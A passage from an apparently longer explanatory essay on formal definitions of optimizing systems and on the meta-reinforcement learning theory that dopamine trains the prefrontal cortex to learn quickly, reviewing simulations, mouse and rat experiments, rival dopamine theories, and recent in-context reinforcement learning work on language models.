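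His answer about the liver is more radical. A person trying to make money, together with the rest of the economy, is an optimizing system, since the person can get around many obstacles. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint denies that we can generally pick out one part of a system as the optimizer. He compares asking which part it is to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really makes a car move. Such questions may have no answer, and he would ask only whether the whole system optimizes.

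Filan replied that the liver is clearly an optimizer, since it reliably does various jobs and helps keep the body stable. He had asked only whether it optimizes for income, and concluded that it does not. One can reconcile these positions by drawing a smaller boundary around the liver and the blood, choosing a healthy range of blood sugar as the target set, and testing that system separately. Passing this test would not show that the liver optimizes for income. A commenter on Filan's post suggested another solution, recognizing that the liver affects Filan's bank balance only through his health. The same difficulty arises for any single part of a brain.

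Filan later found cases that go wrong in the opposite direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024) borrows a type of thought experiment that philosophers use to question whether people are responsible only when they could have done otherwise. Suppose a second librarian would sort the books if the first one didn't. Removing the first librarian would make no difference to the shelf, so by the missing-or-scrambled test she isn't optimizing, even though she sorted every book. Flint's definition avoids this problem. Under it, the library with both librarians is an optimizing system, and the spare librarian makes it more robust.

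### Whether it is only an attractor

A later review posted under *The ground of optimization* argues that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that reaches the target set from anywhere in the basin will still reach it after a disturbance that leaves the system in the basin. Without that condition, the definition describes an ordinary attractor, as Flint more or less acknowledges. The reviewer is right when the configuration space includes everything that affects the system's future, but the condition matters when the space leaves something out. For example, if the space covers only the ball's position, then building a barrier in the valley is a disturbance that the basin doesn't take into account.

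The reviewer's larger complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball reaches its target only in a particular valley. If the definition doesn't require learning, "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, though these call for very different solutions. Flint claims only that optimizing systems include more than agents. But the reviewer notes that his example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent is a tree, and asks for an AI example.

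A reader of the essay proposed a way to reintroduce generality. An object solves a task if adding it to an environment makes the combination an optimizing system for that task's target set. The object's generality increases with the number and variety of tasks it can solve, and with how well it solves them. A robot that can put a vase anywhere in a room would be slightly general. Flint liked the idea, but noted that someone has to give the robot each new location, which in a sense makes it a different object for each task.

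Another reader asked whether a galaxy optimizes for a big black hole, since the large black hole at its center pulls in matter and grows. Flint accepted that it does, just as a ball in a valley optimizes for being at the bottom. He added that a black hole doesn't respond in any meaningful way to obstacles, and that his definition therefore isn't yet a good definition of agency. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* similarly counts attractors as optimizers, though boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class. It also says that no formal definition of an optimizing system has won general acceptance.

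### How to count the states

The target set has to be smaller than the basin, but Flint gives no rule for comparing their sizes. One reader showed that any system can therefore be made to look like a stronger optimizer by adding twenty on-off switches to its description, all of which reset to off at every step. The switches multiply the number of states in the basin by about a million but leave the target set the same size. Similarly, a program that keeps setting a variable to zero looks like a far stronger optimizer if the variable has 64 bits rather than 8. Yudkowsky's measure has the same weakness, as the example of the upside-down books showed.

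The reader suggested always using the simplest description, but doubted that different observers would then agree. Flint insists that states be physical, which helps a little because it rules out purely imaginary switches. It doesn't help with the 64-bit variable, which occupies real memory.

A deeper problem is that a closed system can't move into a smaller set of states if one counts every microscopic arrangement, because total entropy never falls. One reader gave the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores. The mushroom looks more special than the soil, but the atoms in the box have far more possible arrangements after it has grown. One can avoid this problem by ignoring some differences between arrangements, such as exactly how the waste heat has spread, but the reader saw no rigorous way to decide which to ignore.

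The choice also affects how to treat a metal bar that is hot at one end. Its temperature evens out, and does so again if someone reheats the bar, even after the bar loses a small piece. Flint didn't discuss the bar, but he considered whether the whole universe optimizes for maximum entropy. He answered that it does so extremely weakly at best, because nearly all its possible states are close to maximum entropy.

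The size of the bar's target set depends on what we count. In a simple model, each of a thousand packets of heat can be in the left or right half of the bar, and the bar is "even" if each half has between 450 and 550 packets. Only about a tenth of the possible splits are even, so the target set looks small. But those splits contain more than 99% of the possible arrangements of individual packets, so by that count the target set is almost the whole space.

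Flint's answer about the universe uses the second way of counting. The mushroom and the tree would also fail if he counted that way. If he ignores the details of heat to include the tree, it is hard to see how he can exclude the bar. The best reply is probably to accept the bar as another boring optimizer.

### Optimizers that the definition leaves out

A program can also minimize (x² − 2)² without repeated steps. It can set the slope to zero, solve for x to get 0, √2 and −√2, and then compare the function's values at these points. The program finds the best answer if nothing disturbs it, but it isn't robust in Flint's sense, because nothing corrects the mistake if someone overwrites a number halfway through. The reader who raised this example argued that it would be surprising if optimizing had to involve time, since mathematical optimization problems don't.

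Another reader suggested calling such a program a "maximizer" and keeping "optimizer" for a system that improves something step by step. This makes the terms consistent, but Flint's definition then excludes some programs that most people would call optimizers. Many real programs also mix the two methods, taking repeated steps only on smaller problems inside a larger one. After a disturbance, these programs may return to the answer to a smaller problem rather than to the goal of the whole program.

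Some goals have no final state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will always try to go faster, and Flint notes that a bank balance has no upper limit. Several readers proposed replacing the target set with a utility function and requiring the system to keep increasing utility despite disturbances. Flint worried that every system would then qualify, because one can always invent preferences that fit a system's behavior.

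A reader answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens, so the only utility function that fits is one that values all states equally. Flint agreed that this should count as zero optimization and became more open to using preferences. He still wanted a measure of how tightly a system's preferences constrain where it goes, and it couldn't rely on the size of a peak, since the traveller's goal has no peak.

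The opposite case is an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set exactly as it is, and which stops pursuing that goal once anyone has moved a piece. Its target set is the same as its basin, so, like the bottle cap, it does not count as an optimizing system. It may count under a more detailed description, in which the AI blocks any hand that reaches for the board. The basin then includes states in which a hand is approaching and the pieces are still in place, while the target set includes only those in which no hand is near. The AI moves the system from the larger set to the smaller one each time a hand appears.

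## How dopamine could train the prefrontal cortex to learn on its own

Applying either definition to a brain requires knowing which of its states change, how quickly, and what drives the change. The debate about the prefrontal cortex started with a 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues, who propose that the brain learns from reward at two speeds. In their account, dopamine slowly changes the strength of synapses over many tasks, until the activity of the prefrontal cortex becomes a learning procedure of its own. That procedure can learn a new task in a few trials even if no synapse changes. They call this meta-reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from computer simulations of earlier experiments on people, monkeys and rats.

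### What the standard account left unexplained

On the standard account, animals learn which actions lead to reward because dopamine carries a reward prediction error that changes synapses. But recordings show that neurons in the prefrontal cortex also track recent choices, the rewards they brought and the current value of each option, and update this information from trial to trial. These are most of the calculations a reinforcement learning algorithm needs. The brain therefore seems to have two complete systems for learning from reward, one based on changes in synapses and the other on neural activity, and the standard account doesn't explain how they are related.

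Dopamine signals reflect the structure of a task. The monkeys' dopamine neurons, for example, registered a target's new value before the monkeys had tried it again, which a purely model-free system couldn't do. This conflicts with some researchers' earlier suggestion that dopamine handles model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning.

The standard account also had a problem with timing. Animals adjust their choices within seconds, so their synapses would have to change that fast. In 2018, Wang and colleagues knew of no experiment in which a burst of dopamine lasting less than a minute had noticeably changed the strength of a synapse. In many studies, the effect took minutes to build up.

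### Three premises and a model network

The theory rests on three premises, all of which other researchers had already proposed:

- The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network together with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus that it connects to.
- Dopamine adjusts the weights of this network through a model-free procedure driven by reward prediction errors.
- Animals face a series of related tasks, such as many bandit problems with different payoffs, and not a single task.

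Wang and colleagues added the claim that when all three conditions hold, a second learning algorithm emerges without anyone building it in.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson ran the simulations, using a small recurrent network to represent the prefrontal system. In most simulations it had 48 "long short-term memory" units. Such a unit keeps its stored value from one step to the next, much like the perfect-memory unit described earlier, but it also has gates that control when to erase the value, when to let in new information and when to pass the value on. The network learns to operate these gates.

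At each step the network receives its current observation, its previous action and the reward it got. It outputs a probability for each available action and an estimate of the current state's value. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) had introduced the method for machines two years earlier, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. When they removed the reward input, the network did no better than chance on any bandit task.

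Training uses a standard method called advantage actor-critic. It starts from the error

δ = R − V(s)

where V(s) is the network's own estimate of the state's value. R is the discounted reward that the network actually received over the following steps, plus its estimate for the state it had reached by the end of them. This is the reward prediction error from before, calculated over several steps instead of one. The method then changes the weights in the direction

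δ∇log π(a|s) + 0.05 δ∇V(s) + 0.05 ∇H

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would most quickly increase the quantity after it. The term with π, the policy, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The term with V moves the value estimate towards R. H measures how random the policy is, and increasing it slightly keeps the network exploring during training. The two weightings of 0.05 are defaults, which some simulations changed.

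After training, the researchers run the frozen-weight test described earlier. Each episode is a single problem with a set number of trials. The researchers also reset the network's activations at the start of each episode, so nothing carries over from one to the next.

### The bandit test

For the basic test, each training episode was a new two-armed bandit problem of 100 trials, with each arm's probability of paying off drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 20,000 episodes the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new ones. They compared its cumulative regret with that of three well-known strategies:

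- Gittins indices give each arm a score that includes the value of what another pull would teach, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest score. This is the best possible strategy, or very close to it, for an agent that knows how the problems were generated.
- UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus to each arm's average so far. The bonus is larger for arms that the agent has tried less often.
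- Thompson sampling makes a random guess at each arm's payoff, favouring values that fit the evidence so far, and pulls the arm with the highest guess.

The network had less regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but more than Gittins indices. It explored both arms before settling on the better one, and took longer to settle when the payoffs were 60% and 40% than when they were 75% and 25%. These results come from the best five of 100 random training settings. Wang and colleagues picked those five in 2016 using half of the test episodes and reported how they did on the other half.

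They also trained networks on the linked arms described earlier, and these networks found the better arm faster than networks trained on independent arms. But when the researchers tested both groups on independent arms, the networks trained on linked arms did worse, because the procedure they had learned relied on the arms being linked.

Another 2016 test had eleven arms and allowed only five pulls. One arm paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount revealing which arm paid 5. An agent that ignores this clue and tries the other arms in turn collects 11 on average. Pulling the informative arm first and then the best arm four times averages 20.55. The network learned to do this, although its first pull usually paid less than any other arm would have.

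### Simulating experiments on animals and people

Five of the six simulations in the 2018 paper concern learning and the signals that go with it. In the value-coding task, monkeys chose between two targets, and the longer a monkey went without choosing a target, the more likely that target was to give a reward. A target with a starting probability of 0.1 reached 0.34 after three trials without being chosen. It therefore makes sense to choose each target in proportion to the rewards it yields, and the monkeys did so. After about 15,000 training episodes the network did the same, even with reward probabilities that the researchers had left out of training. Neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex carried information about the last choice, its reward and the current value of the options. Wang and Kurth-Nelson found units in the network that carried the same information.

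The volatility simulation copies an experiment in which people chose between two options. For 100 trials the better option stayed the same, and for another 100 the two swapped every 25 trials. People gave more weight to recent results in the volatile period, as they should, and so did the network. About 37% of its units tracked volatility, and when the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most closely, the network learned more slowly. The learning rate for the weights during training was 0.00005. The rates that best described the network's choices in the test were orders of magnitude larger, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because one applies to weights and the other to estimates of value. The weights were frozen during the test, so the fast adjustment can only have come from the activations.

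The inferred-value simulation models the finding that monkeys' dopamine neurons reacted to a target's changed value before the monkeys had tried it again. After 100,000 short training episodes, the network's prediction errors showed the same effect, because V in the formula for δ comes from the recurrent network itself. Once the network's activations reflect that the left target is no longer rewarded, the estimated value of the right target rises, and so does the prediction error when that target appears. In the monkeys, the dopamine response was weaker to an inferred change than to one they had experienced. The model didn't reproduce this difference, though it was a better fit to recordings from another brain area, the lateral habenula.

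Neuroscientists use the two-step task to tell model-based from model-free learning. In the version simulated here, action A leads to state 1 in 80% of trials and to state 2 in the rest, while action B does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. Suppose an animal chooses A, lands in state 2 and gets a reward. A model-free learner will tend to repeat A, but a model-based learner will switch to B, which usually leads to state 2. Rats and people mostly show the model-based pattern, and so did the network after 10,000 training episodes, although a model-free method had set its weights. A model-based algorithm's prediction errors accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's prediction errors. The part of a model-free algorithm's errors that was independent of the model-based ones accounted for almost none. Even so,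 an agent could make the same choices by keeping track of which state is currently more likely to give a reward, without looking ahead, so this task alone can't show that the network plans.

In the oldest experiment, from 1949, Harry Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, and replaced both objects after six trials. At first the monkeys learned slowly with each new pair. After a lot of practice they needed only one trial, because the result of their first choice showed them which object would hide the food in the other five. The researchers turned this into a choice between pictures on a simulated screen and tested the network on pictures it had never seen. It guessed on the first trial and was almost always right after that. However, only 14 of the 50 networks they trained reached this level, and the published learning curves are averages over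 those 14.

The sixth simulation reproduced the effects of artificially blocking or triggering dopamine in rats.

### What the theory assumes about brains

The simulations show that the three premises are enough. A recurrent network that receives its own actions and rewards as inputs can come to learn without further changes to its weights after a model-free method trains it on related tasks. The researchers made only minor adjustments to get the model to learn the tasks and didn't tune it to fit the data, which makes its agreement with the data more impressive. But they aimed only to reproduce the general pattern of each result, and other models may produce the same patterns.

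The simulations don't establish that brains work this way. They show that fast learning doesn't require fast synaptic change, but the brain may still use fast synaptic change. Nobody can freeze all the synapses in a living animal's prefrontal cortex the way one can freeze a network's weights. Most of the simulations also treat the whole prefrontal system as one fully connected network, while the experiments found volatility signals and value signals in different regions.

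The training method is another large assumption. It works backwards through as many as 300 steps of activity to calculate a separate correction for every weight. Dopamine carries a much less specific signal, and the simulations don't address how synapses could get such precise corrections. The theory also assumes an animal's life supplies enough related tasks. In the volatility simulation, 40,000 training episodes represent the experience people had before they came to the laboratory.

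In DeepMind's summary for the public, Wang and colleagues went further and concluded from the frozen-weight tests that the dopamine-like signal also conveys information about the structure of a task, but the tests don't establish this for dopamine. In most of the simulations, the network received the reward as an input, and they acknowledge in the paper that the taste of juice could provide this information in an animal. The network behaved similarly when they fed in the prediction error instead, so the model works with either input.

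The theory makes falsifiable predictions. Disrupting bursts of dopamine while an animal first learns a task like the two-step task should hinder model-based behaviour. Inactivating the prefrontal cortex should remove the signs of task structure from dopamine signals. Since 2018, researchers have tested parts of the theory in animals.

### Meta-reinforcement learning in machines by 2026

Machine learning researchers now apply the idea beyond the small recurrent networks of 2016, and usually call it in-context reinforcement learning, a term that dates from 2023. The "context" is the record of recent events that a model receives as input. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines this kind of learning much as the frozen-weight test would suggest, as a model with fixed parameters using its history with a task to choose better actions later. Newer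 designs such as *METTA* (2026) still combine slow weight changes during training with fast adaptation through memory. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) belongs to a different branch of research, which automates the slow part by having a computer discover the rule for updating the weights.

The early networks did well mainly on problems similar to those they had trained on. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one hypothesis, that the networks matched each new problem to the most similar familiar one and acted as if they were facing that one. This would be a rather limited kind of learning. Later systems cope better with unfamiliar problems, but Moeini and colleagues consider the reason an open question.

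Most of these later systems are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can use the record of past events directly at each step, so it doesn't have to compress them into a running state as a recurrent network does. This makes it more powerful but a less natural model of the loops between the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the path from the early networks to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which adapts to new tasks in a simulated 3D world about as quickly as people do. Training on a larger pool of tasks consistently improved the agent. A larger network helped only if the pool was big enough, and otherwise it overfitted its training tasks. The third premise of the brain theory, a rich supply of related tasks, seems just as important for machines.

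Since late 2025, several groups have applied the method to language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small model three attempts at each task and counted later successes towards the reward for earlier attempts, to encourage exploration. Its success rates on two puzzle games and a shopping task were 11 to 19 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The model matched OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 on these unfamiliar games, with no change to its weights during the test.

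Without such training, language models can miss simple patterns. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a model has to guess a number between 1 and 1000 in each round, and the answer is always either 137 or 793. A good learner should notice this after a few rounds and stop searching the whole range. In games of this kind, three leading models, since replaced by newer ones, sometimes didn't look for a pattern, or noticed it but didn't use it reliably. Training on whole sequences of related games improved a model's performance, even on games outside the training set.

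Changing conditions are also a weakness. If the rules change partway through, the earlier part of the record becomes misleading, and the model has to identify which evidence to discard. The small network in the volatility simulation did this for one simple kind of change, but Run and Ding argue that standard tests of newer systems rarely check whether they can do it.

It is also hard to tell which algorithm a network has learned. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, studied transformers whose regret on bandit problems was close to that of Thompson sampling. If payoffs are fixed, the order of past pulls doesn't affect Thompson sampling, but shuffling the record changed the transformers' choices. Two of the three kinds of transformer had learned from examples labelled with the best arm, and the third by predicting the next action and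 reward in records of expert play. Wang and colleagues' model learned from reward instead, but the same caution applies to it. Low regret shows that a network learns well within an episode, but doesn't show how it learns. That difference matters little for Yudkowsky's measure, but a great deal for a definition that requires internal search.

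## Animal tests of the prefrontal learning model

Wang and colleagues' model assigns slow learning to synapses and fast learning to neural activity, so experimenters can test it by interfering with each separately. If they block synaptic change in the prefrontal cortex while an animal is still getting used to a task, the animal should stop improving from one session to the next. Once the animal is an expert, blocking synaptic change should not stop it from adjusting its choices from trial to trial, but silencing its prefrontal neurons should. The opposite result in either test on experts would count against the model.

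### Blocking plasticity and silencing activity

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues ran all three tests in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). Thirsty mice licked a left or right spout for water. On each trial, the better spout had a 60% chance of receiving a new drop and the other a 10% chance (in some blocks, 52.5% and 17.5%). The better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many daily sessions, the mice learned to favour the side that had recently given them water.

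The researchers used a virus to give neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex a light-sensitive protein. Under blue light, this protein inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme required for synapses to strengthen. The light prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections unchanged, which is fairly close to freezing the weights in one part of an artificial neural network.

For 30 sessions, Hattori and colleagues switched on the light for three seconds after every choice in five mice with the protein and five littermates without it. The two groups did equally well for the first five sessions. Then the mice with the protein fell behind and were still behind in the last ten sessions, both in how often they chose the better side and in how much they relied on recent rewards. In their abstract, Hattori and colleagues call this plasticity necessary for meta-learning. Later they call it necessary for "efficient"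 meta-learning, which fits the data better because the mice with the protein still learned, but slowly. That learning may have come from other brain regions, other kinds of plasticity, or changes outside the three-second window.

Another five mice trained normally until they were experts, and then had the light on in every other session. The light made no detectable difference to their choices. But a small effect could go unnoticed in five mice, and the protein doesn't block every kind of plasticity. For example, synapses could still briefly change how much transmitter they release.

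The researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex before about 13% of choices by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons, in six expert mice over 43 sessions. On those trials, past rewards had almost no influence on the mice's choices. The mice favored one side rather than choosing at random, and this preference drifted slowly over days. Control mice that received the light but lacked the light-sensitive channel behaved as usual.

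On the trials after a silenced one, the mice used past rewards almost normally again, which fits the model less well. If the record of those rewards had existed only in orbitofrontal activity, several seconds of silencing should have erased it. Other regions presumably also hold the record, and Hattori and colleagues suggest that some of them store it stably. The model treats the prefrontal cortex and its loops as one network, so this result doesn't refute it, but the orbitofrontal cortex can't be the entire fast learner.

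The researchers also recorded from orbitofrontal neurons in seven mice throughout training. The signals for the value of the last choice and for the total value of both sides grew stronger. The pattern of activity that represented value changed a lot between early sessions and then stabilized, as did the mice's strategy. Five simulated networks trained on the same task showed similar changes. However, the signal for the difference in value between left and right, which should matter most for choosing, grew stronger in the networks but not in the mice.

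Researchers disagree about what this part of the cortex contributes to choice. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) concluded that value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice. But Hattori and colleagues weakened the influence of past rewards even when they silenced the region only during the roughly two seconds before a choice.

In a more recent experiment, *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) trained four rats in a maze with three foraging patches. At first the rats could do well by relying on recent results. Then the researchers changed the task so that a patch became less rewarding while a rat stayed in it and recovered when the rat went elsewhere. Within a week, the rats were leaving the best patch to visit a poorer one briefly and then returning, often even when the poorer patch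 had just rewarded them.

Sun and colleagues recorded from 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex and used their activity to estimate how attractive the rat found leaving its current patch. On the first day of the new rule, a reward made leaving less attractive. By days five to seven, leaving became more attractive even after a reward, as it should when a patch is about to run down. In three of the four rats, the estimate also came to drop much further when the rat entered a new patch, before it found out whether there was food. The average strength of individual neurons' value signals hardly changed, so the difference lay in how the activity of the whole population changed over time. One would expect this if slow learning reshapes a fast learning procedure, but Sun and colleagues neither measured nor blocked synaptic change.

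### A rival account of what trains the cortex

These experiments support the idea that learning happens at two speeds, but they don't show how the cortex learns its fast procedure. Wang and colleagues say it learns from reward, through dopamine. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, propose instead that the cortex learns to predict what the animal will observe next, and that dopamine trains only the basal ganglia.

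They trained 18 mice on a version of the two-step task in which the first choice was between a left and a right port, and could lead to either an upper or a lower port. For a while the upper port gave water on 80% of visits and the lower one on 20%, and then the odds changed. The best first choice therefore depended on which of these two ports was currently more likely to give water, a single hidden state that the mice could infer from where they found water.

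The dopamine recordings suggest that the mice did so. If a mouse had just received water at the upper port, its dopamine response was weaker when the lower port opened on the next trial, even though nothing had happened at the lower port to make it seem worse. This is the same kind of inference the monkeys made when their dopamine neurons registered a target's new value before they had tried it. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (2018) gives earlier evidence from mice that had long experience of two reward sizes and then received sizes in between. Their dopamine responses fitted prediction errors based on the mouse's guess about which of the two familiar situations it was in, rather than simply rising with the size of the reward.

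Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then used light to activate light-sensitive dopamine neurons in seven mice on a quarter of trials, with five other mice as controls. Activating the neurons just after the first choice made the mice slightly more likely to repeat that choice. Activating them at the outcome, when the natural dopamine response is largest, had no effect on the next choice. Inhibiting the neurons at the outcome in another seven mice also had no effect.

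The same light changed behaviour in simpler tests, which suggests that the null result was not just due to a weak manipulation. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and these favoured "no effect" by about 21 to 1 for activation and 16 to 1 for inhibition. In a well-trained mouse, water therefore seems to change the next choice because it provides information about the ports, not because it releases dopamine.

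This result is a problem for the standard account, in which each dopamine burst updates the values that guide the next choice. It is less of a problem for Wang and colleagues' model, whose network barely changes its weights from one trial to the next. But it counts against the version in which the network receives the prediction error as an input instead of the reward, and favours the version in which information about rewards arrives through the senses. If the prefrontal cortex learned about rewards through dopamine, an artificial burst should have acted like a reward and changed the next choice.

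In the rival model, a recurrent network represents the prefrontal cortex and learns to predict the next observation from earlier observations and actions. To predict whether water will come, it has to keep track of which port is good. A simpler feed-forward network, representing the basal ganglia, receives the first network's activity and uses prediction errors to learn which action to take in each situation. The model still adjusted its choices from trial to trial after training, when all its weights were frozen.

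The model also explains why the timing of the burst matters. Dopamine strengthens the action the mouse has just taken, in the situation where it took it. A burst just after the first choice therefore strengthens going left, while a burst at the outcome strengthens poking the upper port when it is open, which does not affect whether the mouse goes left next time. In 12 simulated runs, the model reproduced both results. It did so by letting a single burst change the basal ganglia network's weights enough to affect the next trial, which is faster than the dopamine-driven changes Wang and colleagues had in mind.

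The two models agree that a network can learn quickly through changes in activity while its weights stay fixed. They disagree about whether dopamine trains the prefrontal network. The existing experiments don't settle this, because Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' mice had already trained for four to six weeks, and Hattori and colleagues blocked synaptic strengthening regardless of what was driving it. A better test would be to block dopamine only in the prefrontal cortex while animals first learn the task. If Wang and colleagues are right, the animals should have trouble learning to track the good port, but under the rival model they should learn normally because dopamine would still reach the basal ganglia.

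Some other results make the rival model plausible. Devitt, in *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed*, reports that trained rats could no longer distinguish hidden states after researchers disrupted their orbitofrontal cortex, though this would be expected on either model. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025) reports that mice learned a task faster if they had first spent ten days running through a virtual corridor without rewards. Brains can evidently learn something useful from observation alone, but the mice's task was to tell visual patterns apart, so the result doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex learns its fast procedure that way.

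### What dopamine signals

Both models assume that dopamine carries a reward prediction error. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that it instead helps animals work backwards from a reward to its cause. In their model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), an animal learns how often a tone came before food, compared with chance, whereas in the standard account it learns how often food follows a tone.

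They ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories make different predictions, and concluded that the results fitted ANCCR. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops are completely unexpected, so the prediction error should start high and then fall slightly. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

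In another test, one cue led to a second cue and then to a reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine from the time of the second cue until the reward. If the mice used temporal-difference learning, which passes value back one step at a time, they shouldn't have learned to expect anything from the first cue. Every mouse learned the task anyway, and its dopamine neurons came to respond to the first cue.

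Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the standard theory might fit their data under different assumptions about how a mouse divides its experience into states. They object that nothing limits these assumptions, which makes the theory very hard to refute.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the standard theory with an experiment on 30 mice. An odour was followed by water 75% of the time. One group then also received extra water without warning, while another group received the same amount after a different odour. The original odour came before the same share of rewards in both groups, so an account that works backwards from rewards predicts that responses to that odour would decline equally. But the mice licked less in response to it only when the extra water was unannounced, and their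 dopamine response to it also fell much more in that group.

Temporal-difference learning can explain the decline if waiting between trials has a value of its own. Suppose the odour has a value of 0.75 and waiting has a value of 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the error when the odour arrives is 0.65. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the error falls to 0.35.

It is harder to explain why announced water had so little effect. If the model assumes that mice time everything perfectly, it wrongly predicts a decline in both groups, so Qian and colleagues needed a more suitable set of states. Jeong and colleagues complained about this flexibility in choosing states. The best reply is that recurrent networks trained with temporal-difference errors developed similar states without anyone choosing them.

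A commentary in the same issue, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the results as confirmation that dopamine signals prediction errors. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) disputes this interpretation. If two odours both come before the same water, mice may treat them as partly equivalent, and water that follows the second odour would then maintain the original odour's association. Whether Qian and colleagues' result counts against ANCCR therefore depends on how much mice generalize between odours.

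Each side has gained further evidence. According to The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, a team led by Naoshige Uchida, who also worked on the odour experiment, found that dopamine neurons in mice calculate the temporal-difference error from signals that start in one type of striatal neuron. On the other side, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the amount mice learn from each reward increases in direct proportion to the time between rewards. A mouse would then learn about as much in an hour from six pairings of a cue and a reward as from sixty. A model that works backwards from rewards can explain this finding, whereas models that learn a fixed amount from each trial predict that the mouse would learn far more from sixty pairings.

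Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, raise a different objection. They accept that dopamine often resembles a prediction error, but argue that it controls how much an animal learns from a trial, while another signal determines the direction. Their mice heard a tone, received sweetened water a second after it ended, and gradually learned to start licking before the water arrived. The researchers roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to the water. In five mice they did this only on trials when the mouse had licked early, and in six others only on trials when it hadn't.

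The first five mice licked early less often, and the other six did so more often. If extra dopamine simply rewarded whatever the mouse had just done, the first five should also have licked early more often. Coddington and colleagues explain these results by how well the mouse performs on each kind of trial. A mouse that licks early already collects the water about as fast as it can, so random variation tends to make it slower than usual. Its errors are therefore negative on average, and learning more from them moves it away from early licking.

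When the researchers gave four mice much stronger stimulation after early licks, the effect reversed and early licking increased. They note that stimulation this strong is common in the field. Some of the evidence that dopamine acts as an error signal may therefore come from unnaturally large bursts.

In Wang and colleagues' prefrontal model, the training rule multiplies each weight change by δ, which sets both the size and the direction of the change. If dopamine supplies only the size, the model would have to change considerably, because it has no other source for the direction.

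Dopamine may also teach animals about more than reward. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented a cue after a reward instead of before it. Animals normally learn about such a cue, but they didn't when the researchers inhibited dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue. Seitz and colleagues suggest that dopamine is a general teaching signal rather than a signal of value. If so, it could help train the cortex to predict observations, and the two models would be more similar than they seem.

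### Which parts of the model hold up

The evidence is strongest for the model's division between slow and fast learning. In mice, improvement across sessions depends partly on plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex. Once mice are expert at the task, their use of recent rewards depends on activity in that region, but apparently not on the same plasticity. These findings come mainly from one laboratory, which tested small groups of mice on a single task. Experiments with several tasks also provide good evidence that dopamine signals reflect what an animal has inferred about a task, as the model predicts.

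Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine carries a signed prediction error, and whether reward or the prediction of observations trains the cortex. None of these experiments tested Wang and colleagues' predictions about disrupting dopamine during early training and inactivating the prefrontal cortex. The experiments also did not compare animals that had practised many related tasks with animals that had practised only one, or show how a broad signal like dopamine could correct individual synapses.

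The dispute over training affects Scholl's claim that this is a case of mesa-optimization. If Wang and colleagues are right, the base optimizer trains the prefrontal cortex to obtain reward. If the rival model is right, the process that shapes the cortex reduces errors in predicting observations, and only the basal ganglia learn directly from reward. The trained cortex might behave much the same in both cases, but the objective that shaped it would be different.

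## Counting the optimization power of a learning animal

We can calculate an animal's optimization power without knowing how dopamine trains the cortex, because the formula uses only outcomes. For example, a mouse might make 100 choices between two levers (a two-armed bandit), one that gives juice 75% of the time and one that gives it 25% of the time, and pick the better lever 90 times. Real mice can do about this well. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues, 2024), the levers gave a reward 70% and 10% of the time and swapped without warning, and trained mice chose the better lever about 90% of the time by the end of each block.

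### Ninety good choices in a hundred

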